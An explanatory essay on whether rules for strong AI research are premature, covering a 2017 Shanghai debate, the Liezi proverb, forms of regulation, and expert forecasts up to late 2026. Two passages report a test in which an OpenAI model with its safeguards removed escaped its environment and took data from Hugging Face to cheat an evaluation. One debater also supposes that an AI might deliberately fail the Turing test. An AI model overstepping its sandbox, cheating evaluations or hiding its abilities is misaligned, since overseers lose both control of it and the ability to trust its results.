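# Is It Too Early to Regulate Strong AI Research? The Charge of Worrying About the Sky and the Replies to It

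## What is the dispute about early rules for strong AI research?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. For decades, scientists, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed about whether research towards it needs ethical or legal rules before anyone has built such a system. Opponents say the danger is too remote or too poorly understood for rules to make sense yet, and that rules would hold back research. Supporters answer that people may need years to devise a safeguard and agree on it, so waiting until the danger is plain could leave too little time.

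Most of this dispute comes from a single public debate in Shanghai on 8 July 2017. The newspaper Wenhui Daily had invited Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, to lecture on the state of AI twenty years after the chess computer Deep Blue. Three other professors joined Wei on stage: the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, the neuroscientist Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai, who chaired. The transcript appeared ten days later in Wenhui Daily's *人工智能* ("Artificial Intelligence", 2017).

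### The Shanghai debate

Jiang's case began with jobs. Jiang observed that AI specialists promise new technology will create jobs, yet also predict that machines could take over more than 90 per cent of all jobs, and asked whether the 90 per cent includes the new ones. Jiang moved from mass unemployment to irreversible social instability, and then rather quickly to the destruction of humanity. Lin was unimpressed and replied that either people would wipe out the machines or the machines would wipe out people, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Lin gave no basis for that number, which is an odd one to offer in AI's defence. Jiang asked why people should build the machines, then, and argued that some technologies do enough harm that people have to stop them at the source.

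Jiang then asked Wei, whose slides had mentioned driverless cars and the difficulty of finding anyone guilty after a crash, what he or she could do about it. Wei answered that researchers still understood these harms only slightly, so they would keep advancing the technology. When pressed, Wei agreed that this was a problem and gave an example. A car's camera can mistake other red and green objects for traffic lights, so engineers might give every junction an internet address and let the car look up the state of the light. Anyone who hacked the site could then cause a crash, but a designer who had never tried the method would still try it.

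Jiang then cited a Chinese saying that warns against rearing a tiger that will later do harm. Jiang had often applied it to AI, and people had replied that the tiger was still small and a long way from eating anyone. Jiang argued that it would be more reasonable to think through the dangers first and then decide whether to keep a tiger. Wei replied that while risks are small or still under control, researchers think more about the technical challenge and whether something can work. That is probably an accurate description of how engineers behave, but it does little to answer Jiang's point that people can still decide not to keep the tiger while it is small.

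Lin also replied that harm is caused by the people who use a technology, not the scientists who make it. Lin added that if China stopped, American and British scientists would speed up, leaving China as weak as it had been a century before.

The speakers did not split cleanly into supporters and opponents of regulation. Jiang conceded Lin's point about rivals and said AI was one of the contested technologies that a country now has no choice but to pursue. Jiang also said military AI called for the attitude China had once taken toward its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Wei, who had just defended pressing on with research, made the only concrete legal proposal of the day, suggesting that AI might need legal limits like those already placed on cloning. Wei said researchers could simulate calculation, reasoning and memory, but might have to stop when they reached human consciousness. Lin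 expected governments instead to spend heavily on conscious robots.

Lawmakers who adopted Wei's line would be forbidding researchers to cross a point that nobody knows how to locate, a difficulty that follows from Wei's own remarks. In answer to an audience question, which Wenhui Daily (2017) printed a day after the main transcript, Wei listed consciousness among four unsolved basic problems of science, along with the composition of matter, the origin of the universe and the evolution of life. The usual scientific method of breaking a thing into parts might not be enough to explain how consciousness arises. Jiang had also worried on stage that an AI with bad intentions might deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to avoid alarming anyone.

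### The man who feared the sky

Chinese also has an idiom for the opposite fault, groundless fear of a danger that will not come. The idiom, *qi ren you tian* ("the man of Qi worries about the sky"), goes back to the *Liezi*, a Daoist book named after the master Lie Yukou. If Lie was a real person, he lived before the end of the fourth century BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Liezi*.

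In A. C. Graham's 1960 translation of *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, a man from the country of Qi is so afraid that heaven and earth will fall and leave him nowhere to live that he forgets to eat and sleep. A second man, worried about the first man's worrying, tells him that heaven is only accumulated air, which he walks about in all day. He says the sun, moon and stars are shining air and could not hurt anyone even if they fell. The earth, he adds, is accumulated soil that fills every direction and doesn't give way though people stamp on it all day. Both men cheer up.

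Popular versions such as 5000yan's *杞人忧天 (The Man of Qi Fears the Sky)* stop there, which makes the fearful man a simple fool. In the book, a sage called Ch'ang-lu-tzu then hears of the conversation and replies that if heaven and earth are accumulations of air and soil, nobody can say they will not perish. They are the largest of things, they will last a long time, and nobody can easily predict their end. He calls worrying about it "wide of the mark", but he also calls the claim that it will never happen "open to objection". Heaven and earth will perish eventually, he says, and "If we happen to be here when they do, why shouldn't we worry?" Liezi then hears of this and calls both opinions nonsense. He says we can never know whether heaven and earth will perish, and the living and the dead know nothing of each other's state, so he sees no reason to care.

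The comforter is right that the sky will stay up for now, but his reasons are bad because his astronomy is badly wrong. Ch'ang-lu-tzu's position is more interesting for a dispute about timing because it separates how far off a danger is from whether it is real, which the idiom treats as one question. Giles (1912) translates the speech similarly in *Taoist Teachings*, with a note that the decay will be too gradual for anyone to perceive. On that reading, people could not count on a clear warning before the end.

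The sky and the tiger also differ in whether people can do anything about the danger. Nobody in the *Liezi* can hold up the sky, so worrying would not help the man of Qi even if he were right. A tiger, however, has a keeper. Strong AI is like the tiger because it would come about through the choices of people who fund and carry out research, and they could choose otherwise. Early action is therefore possible, but a proverb cannot settle whether it is worth taking yet. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, an attack on the fashion for AI among Chinese legal scholars, Liu Yanhong (2019) mocked the proverb used on the other side, about mending the house before it rains. Liu asked whether lawyers, if they are to prepare for whatever might turn up, should now draft rules for aliens and Iron Man.

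### What the terms mean

The definition of strong AI given above is based on ability, but some Chinese authors define the term differently. In *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界*, a 2016 essay on how strong AI will change the world, Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun reserve it for machines with a consciousness of their own. They class a machine without one as weak AI, a tool, even if it passes the Turing test. They argue that strong AI would deserve the rights and dignity of a human being, and that people ought to see such machines as their descendants, produced by a new method of reproduction. If these machines one day replaced us, Zhai and Peng would see that as a step in human evolution, not a disaster. They therefore want separate ethical rules for weak and strong AI, with the rules for strong AI meant in large part to protect the machine.

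In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？*, an article on whether AI can bear criminal responsibility, Ye Liangfang also includes mind and consciousness in the concept of strong AI, and concludes that nobody will ever make it. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on technical safeguards, Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues (2021) translate the Chinese term for "strong AI" as "artificial general intelligence", but they still list uncontrollable autonomous consciousness among its sources of risk.

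Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI at about human level across a wide range of tasks. In Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's People's Daily interview, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described it as an information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or matches human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Zeng adds that it would be close to a living thing and would develop self-awareness. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter reproduced in *AI researchers call for ban on super intelligence development*, describes systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, without mentioning consciousness.

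The choice of definition affects both how rules can be written and what "distant" means. Researchers can test abilities, however crudely, so a rule based on abilities can at least name the tests, while a rule based on consciousness runs into Wei's problem. An AI could also do all the intellectual work that people do while philosophers still argued over whether it was conscious, and on Zhai and Peng's definition strong AI would not yet have arrived. From here on, strong AI means the kind defined by ability unless an author says otherwise.

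### Kinds of rule

People who want to regulate AI research may want something as mild as an ethics code, a list of principles that researchers or companies promise to follow, often with no penalty for breaking the promise. Electronics360's *Strong AI Principles Now* (2018) called for principles immediately, while granting that strong AI might be far off or never arrive. Such principles are easy to adopt early but may not achieve much.

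Review boards assess particular projects and can demand changes or refuse approval. Dai Yibin (2025) describes Chinese measures of this type in *智能机器人该不该拥有『心智』*, an essay on AI ethics. Under these measures, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI are responsible for their own ethics management. Those with the means should set up a committee with members from technology, applications, ethics and law. The committee guides researchers in assessing risks, follows projects from start to finish and runs training.

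Under licensing, nobody may do the activity without permission from an outside authority. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the effects of AI at Stanford, proposes something close to this in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 Persuasion article that argues against a ban. He wants independent experts to be able to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

A moratorium temporarily halts a defined kind of research, by agreement or by law, whereas a ban has no planned end. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) describes the open letter on superintelligence as a call for a temporary "prohibition", but a prohibition that lasts until a hard-to-meet condition is satisfied might be permanent.

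Any of these can apply to research or to products, and that choice matters more than how severe the rule is. A rule on products takes effect when someone sells or uses a system. A rule on research applies earlier, to the experiments or methods themselves. Lin's belief that users cause the harm leads naturally to rules on products and uses, and Kaplan too would limit what people may do with AI. Jiang's wish to stop some technologies at the source leads to rules on research.

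Some argue for regulating AI at the research stage because nobody can take back a discovery. *Why a research ban?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book against building superintelligence, cites a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train today's language models on specialised commercial chips. If later research let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, any measures against superintelligence would have to be more intrusive and would fail sooner. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is as dangerous as the book claims. But the point that discoveries can't be taken back doesn't depend on the details of AI, and a rule that applies only once there is a product can't address it.

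Kaplan's own article describes an incident that poses a problem for limiting rules to products. OpenAI had switched off a model's safeguards and told it, as a test, to attempt advanced attacks on computer systems. The model got out of its test environment, reached the internet and took information from another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the evaluation. Kaplan thinks this shows a machine carrying out its task without forming goals of its own. That may be right, but the harm reached an outside company during a test, before any customer was involved.

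### What "too early" can mean

The complaint that rules would come too early is really several complaints, and they need different answers.

One claim is that strong AI is still too far off to regulate. *Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation?*, in The Conversation, recounts that in 2017 Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg thought the technology was nowhere near advanced enough for fears of a robot takeover to be realistic. Wei's lecture gave this view some support by listing goals that AI researchers had missed, some by decades. Forecasts bear directly on this claim, and the passing of time can refute it. The claim supports only delaying regulation, and the length of the delay depends on how long the safeguards would take to prepare. Ye's view that conscious AI is impossible is a different claim, because it leaves no date to wait for.

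Some people add that researchers will eventually solve some of AI's problems. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the threat of superintelligence should lead us to delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar admitted that AI raises problems nobody can solve now, but he distinguished those people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. On this view, the mere fact that a problem is unsolved is a poor reason to slow down.

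One objection to early rules is that nobody knows what to regulate. Kaplan says no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from current ones or identifies the research that leads there. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation, similarly criticizes calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as one uniform thing and overlooking differences in stage, ability and setting. Liu mixes this objection with one about distance, arguing that scientists cannot say when strong AI will come, so jurists who write laws for it will produce articles that go unused. But how far off a danger is doesn't determine how hard it is to define.

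Another objection is that rules would hinder free inquiry, as the title of Durrani (2023), *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*, suggests. This objection does not depend on timing. If rules on research are wrong because they obstruct the search for knowledge, they will be just as wrong on the eve of strong AI. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, a paper on the study of AI risk, treats the same freedom as a problem and lists the absence of any forbidden zone in innovation among the reasons why present governance cannot contain the risks of strong AI. Lin's remark about American and British scientists is also independent of timing, because it is a claim that rules would be futile whenever they were introduced.

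The complaint that early rules would stifle science rests largely on the complaint that nobody can write them precisely. If no laboratory is anywhere near strong AI, a rule confined to strong AI would interrupt nobody's work today and would restrict free inquiry only slightly. The restriction becomes serious when the rule also covers ordinary AI research, as it will if nobody can say where ordinary research ends. Kaplan concludes that without a test, the only effective ban would be one on all related research.

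## Why did many experts call such rules premature, and how did their time estimates hold up?

Long before anyone drafted a ban on superintelligence, computer scientists were telling worried outsiders that there was nothing to regulate. Their earliest arguments were not about when strong AI would arrive.

### Machines without a will

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, warned that people might lose track of what learning machines were doing. He wrote in the subtitle that such machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". One of his examples was a machine that plays war games. If its rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country loses everything it cares about. He also retold the fable of the sorcerer's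 apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes a passage from the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

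If Samuel was right, rules to restrain machines would be pointless in any century, so "premature" is too weak a word for his position. But his argument doesn't address Wiener's fear, which didn't depend on machines having a will. The broom in the fable has no will, and the apprentice nearly drowns because it carries water as he told it to. Samuel left room for this by allowing that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions", since an aim derived from an instruction can surprise the person who gave the instruction. The OpenAI model that left its test environment and took information from Hugging Face was arguably following its programmers' intentions in this sense.

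Samuel kept his view in later writing. He called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and was still writing about Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). Others made similar arguments later. When the White House asked the public for comments on AI in 2016, Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce replied that AI operates within limits people set, and that fears of rogue AI depend on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. Day's comment appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

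### A field that seemed slow

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, assembled a panel of leading researchers to think about the long-term future of their field. In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain what autonomous systems do.

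The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs chose the site partly for that association, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that the two situations differed. The biologists had faced fast-moving discoveries that needed an urgent response, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. The panel's members were sceptical that computers would set off an intelligence explosion by designing computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public about this scepticism and turning attention to more immediate problems.

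The panel wanted more research on how to verify the range of things a complex system might do. It also wanted security researchers to start work on malicious software that learns about its victims, "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". So it did not object to preparing for a harm nobody had yet seen. Its members thought clever malware was easy to imagine but an intelligence explosion was unlikely. They proposed research and public education rather than rules on research.

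These experts took comfort from slow progress, but their view of the pace soon went out of date. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood of 2009 as "no high urgency for immediate action" and reported that a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

### Mars and jet aircraft

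Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, made this objection in 2015. In the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may colonise Mars hundreds of years from now, and overpopulation and pollution may then kill many of them, but nobody can do anything useful about it today.

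Ng gave reasons for his joke. He saw no realistic path from the software his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. He thought human-level AI would need algorithms very different from the existing ones, and he offered machine translation as evidence. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. Two years later, he complained that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the problem of lost jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017).

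Ng was right that machines learned less efficiently than people, and researchers still complain about it. But an inefficient system can still learn a great deal if its makers have enough resources, so the translation example was weaker evidence than it seemed that strong AI was far off.

Ng's claim that there was nothing productive to do was already doubtful a year later. In its answer to the White House, which MIRI reprinted, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford listed four "shovel ready" research topics. These were how to supervise a learning system when people can rarely tell it whether it is doing well, how to keep a system from resisting when people interrupt it, how to stop a system from taking its objective too literally, and how to infer what users want without asking them. Researchers could work on all four without knowing what strong AI would look like. But these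 are research topics, not rules, so Ng could have accepted them all and still opposed regulation.

In a written version of the comparison, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng added that we haven't even landed on Mars yet. Before Mars could be overpopulated, people would have to land, build settlements and raise several generations there, and everyone on Earth could watch them do it. The comparison therefore reassures us only on a second assumption, that strong AI would develop just as slowly and visibly.

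According to TechSpot, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make a turbojet safe. A few months later, he used a similar comparison to argue against regulation in a Financial Times interview. In Gizmodo's summary, he argued that restraining AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he called it "incredibly counterproductive" to regulate research and development and accused companies that wanted such rules of seeking "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to suit themselves. He also thought existing AI had less capacity to learn than a cat.

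LeCun objected to rules on AI research, but not to all regulation of AI. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports that he expected companies that use AI in industries such as pharmaceuticals to follow the strict rules those industries already have.

LeCun's jet comparison is better than the Martian one because it explains why early work might be useless, not merely a low priority. Much of what makes an engine safe depends on how the engine works, and an engineer who has never seen one would be guessing. But the comparison leaves out the years in which engineers built jets, crashed some and improved the next ones. Designers can learn from a crash because the rest of the world survives it. People who fear strong AI mostly doubt that its designers would get the same chance.

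### The White House and the argument for the same policy either way

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen specialists led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first in a planned series of reports from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. Existing systems were specialized, and each had taken years of research and careful construction. The panel wrote that a race of superhuman robots would not appear soon and was probably not even possible.

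The panel also argued that alarm could do harm. If society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and either would hinder work on making it safe. This is a stronger objection than saying that strong AI is far off, which implies only that early rules would be useless. Rules that push research out of sight could leave everyone worse off than having no rules.

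A month later, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the covering letter, two senior advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next twenty years. The council's technology committee agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

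The committee made the most careful version of the objection, because its case for leaving long-term fears out of current policy did not depend entirely on that date. If the fears are groundless, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and pay for research. If the fears are justified, the best way to build the ability to handle extreme risks is to practise on the milder ones that already exist, while investing in research on more capable systems and how to manage them. These policies are almost identical, so officials can act without settling the dispute.

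This position has much in its favor. It lets people who disagree about superintelligence agree on a budget. It also requires some government action, and the committee accepted that it was prudent to give "some attention" to harmful superintelligence.

But the lists match only while there is plenty of time. Practising on small problems is a good plan for someone with thirty years, but not for someone with two. The policy in dispute, a limit on research towards strong AI, makes sense only if the fears are justified, so it would appear on only one list. The committee could leave it off both only by assuming that nobody needed to start on it yet, which is the point the two sides disagree about.

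Officials also planned to watch for signs that they were wrong. President Obama told Wired, in a passage MIRI quoted, that if general intelligence were three or five decades off, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and deal with it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had likewise opened the first of the White House's conferences that year by arguing that there would be ample time to address the longer-term concerns later.

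The National Science and Technology Council asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting close. Some suggested a single system that handles broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine housecleaning a person can. Others suggested a single method that replaces the many separate methods AI then relied on. Among those who named a specific technical challenge, the most common answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to something new. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. The council recommended that a subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, but noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

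The White House received 161 public comments, and the council found a general consensus among them that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that nobody should curtail research because of false perceptions of a threat. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said superhuman AI was decades away and perhaps impossible, and warned that inflated hopes led to disappointment and then to a backlash against research. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept to science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. He also argued that private firms were already ahead of the problem, but his example has held up worse than most of the forecasts. He cited OpenAI, which was then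 a non-profit and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The commenters generally opposed broad rules, but some of the same people wanted a good deal of early preparation. Smith's submission called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on systems that learn their users' values, so that researchers would not have to react to serious problems later. Manuel Beltran of Boeing put the ethics of pursuing general AI at all among the most pressing questions in the field.

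These verdicts were also less independent than they look, because a fairly small circle of eminent people had reached the same opinion several times. Etzioni, Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus all sat on the AAAI panel in 2009. Etzioni and Kraus then sat on the Stanford panel, while Grosz chaired the committee that set the panel's task, and Horvitz was a member of that committee. The White House report cites the Stanford report.

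### What the surveys measured

The National Science and Technology Council did have figures from a wider group. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 80 per cent of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI would come eventually, and half thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. These figures are hard to reconcile with the covering letter, which called arrival before late 2036 "very unlikely". A researcher who held both views would have to place nearly all of that 50 per cent probability between late 2036 and 2040. In a footnote, the council also put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, so the word "consensus" overstated how much experts agreed.

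The council had better reasons to distrust the optimists. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 showed that most placed general AI about twenty years ahead, regardless of when they were made. But the council cited a large review of past technology forecasts, in which those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips. That finding also applies to confident predictions that something won't happen for twenty years.

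Etzioni ran his own poll of AAAI Fellows in 2016 and published it under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Zeng and Sun report in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* that 80 Fellows answered and that 75 per cent of them thought superintelligence achievable. That figure doesn't show whether they thought it dangerous, because people who think superintelligence achievable may either dread it or look forward to it.

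Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires in their own survey in China between May and July 2021. They defined strong AI by ability, including both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 77 per cent of respondents said people should develop it, and 68 per cent said it would put human existence at risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both views. The 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies were slightly more likely than the rest to see this risk (72 per cent) and to support development (79 per cent).

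These percentages don't represent the views of people in China, or even of Chinese AI researchers. Zeng and Sun put the questionnaire online and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, so respondents chose themselves. Only about 29 per cent were AI scholars or worked in AI development, and nearly 40 per cent had occupations outside research.

In the survey, 89.08 per cent of participants chose some date for strong AI, and about 11 per cent said never. The most popular answer was 2050. Zeng and Sun write that around 90 per cent chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compare this with a 2018 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the corresponding date for AI scholars was about 2109, and conclude that Chinese researchers expect a somewhat longer wait. But "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89 per cent includes everyone who chose any date, even those who expected strong AI within ten years.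 The figure therefore can't show whether Chinese researchers expect a longer or shorter wait than researchers elsewhere.

Even the "never" figure is slightly unreliable. About 12 per cent of the AI scholars and developers gave no date for strong AI, but about 24 per cent had not said it was achievable. Roughly one in ten therefore seem to have given a date without having said that strong AI was possible.

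Zeng and Sun asked the honoured experts which animal, at most, an autonomous AI could match by 2030. This question is more useful now because its deadline is close. The most common reply, from 27 per cent, was that nobody would build autonomous AI by then. Another 21 per cent said a fruit fly and 16 per cent said a rat. Fewer than 5 per cent, about three people, said a human.

Despite the long wait, Zeng and Sun defended doing ethical research on strong AI before it exists, because nobody can guarantee that the solutions will be ready before the technology is. They wrote that such research is "not groundless anxiety", which is the fault the proverb attributes to the man of Qi.

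### How near strong AI looks in late 2026

Nobody has built strong AI yet, but it is much closer than it was. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* in November that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. Patel has argued for a year and a half that the models lack basic ways of learning on the job.

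The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the remaining progress towards strong AI to be quick. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is more than strong AI requires.

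Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80 per cent of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then made several projections. Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line led to the second half of 2027, and fitting a curve to the productivity gains that staff report led to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

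Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of them extend recent trends and several depend on events inside one company. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the dates shift together. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and admitted that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

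The group's own record is another reason for caution, and it contains errors in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made 2027 their single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

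Less than three months before the November estimate, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November. These forecasters follow AI progress for a living and publish a forecast every few months. If they didn't foresee it, the plan for officials to notice strong AI approaching and respond at leisure looks rather unreliable.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. He gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two differ mainly over a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research without extra computing power or new real-world data. Better systems would use the same chips more efficiently to produce still better systems, and several years of progress could fit into months. Erdil thinks there is little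 evidence that the loop would go that far and puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but unlike Ng, he doesn't claim that the danger is centuries away. He and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan on either view. Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is closer to Kokotajlo. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

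### Which estimates failed

Some of the old estimates can't be judged yet. The twenty years in the White House letter run until October 2036. If Erdil's median is right, strong AI may well arrive after that, and the letter's "very unlikely" will turn out to have been overconfident but not false. It is also too early to say that the Chinese respondents who chose 2050 were wrong. Ng's "hundreds of years" looks much less plausible, since even the sceptic in Patel's debate now gives strong AI even odds of arriving within fourteen years. In 2016 the council passed over 2040 as one highly uncertain survey result, but that year is now the cautious forecast.

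The descriptions of AI that supported the estimates have held up worse than the estimates themselves. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel, looking ahead as far as 2030, foresaw only specialised systems, each needing years of its own research. Today a single language model writes programs, proves theorems, translates Chinese into French and composes Russian verse. The council's advisers had given the last two as an example of transfer learning. Much of the hoped-for merging of methods has also happened. The housecleaning robot has not arrived. Erdil expects that machines in 2027 will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is some way short of cleaning a house. If officials waited for the robot before acting, AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis first.

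A poor forecast of when a technology will arrive doesn't prove that the people who wanted early rules were right, because lawmakers might still have been unable to write good ones in the meantime. Lawmakers in 2009 or 2016 would have had to learn about AI from the same experts, who were picturing specialised systems. They might well have written careful rules for driverless cars and household robots that didn't cover the training of language models. Liu Yanhong's complaint about laws for imaginary machines would have had some force even if the machines were only ten years away.

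Early rules could also have done harm. The Stanford panel feared that suspicion would drive research underground. That prediction was about how people respond to rules, so strong AI coming closer than the panel expected does not disprove it. No major government restricted AI research in 2016, so nobody knows whether the laboratories would have complied, moved abroad or hidden their work.

The failed forecasts weaken the objection in one important respect. Ng, Obama and Etzioni said there would be time to prepare later, but to be confident of that, they needed to know roughly how much time there was.

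## Does a long timeline give a reason to wait?

Whether there will be time to prepare later depends on how long strong AI takes to arrive and how long the preparation takes. The sceptics talked mostly about the arrival date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start worrying also depends on how long people need to devise a solution and put it into effect.

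Russell gave the example of a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He wrote that governments would begin an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how long it would take to develop a defence. This uncertainty is the most important reason to start early, since engineers who knew that the job took exactly five years could wait until 2060.

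Russell also answered Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies and governments spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

An older comparison comes from *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It imagines a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and suggests that humanity is more or less replying that the aliens should call when they get here and we will leave the lights on. In Russell's book *Human Compatible*, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens give a range of 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic out-of-office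 reply.

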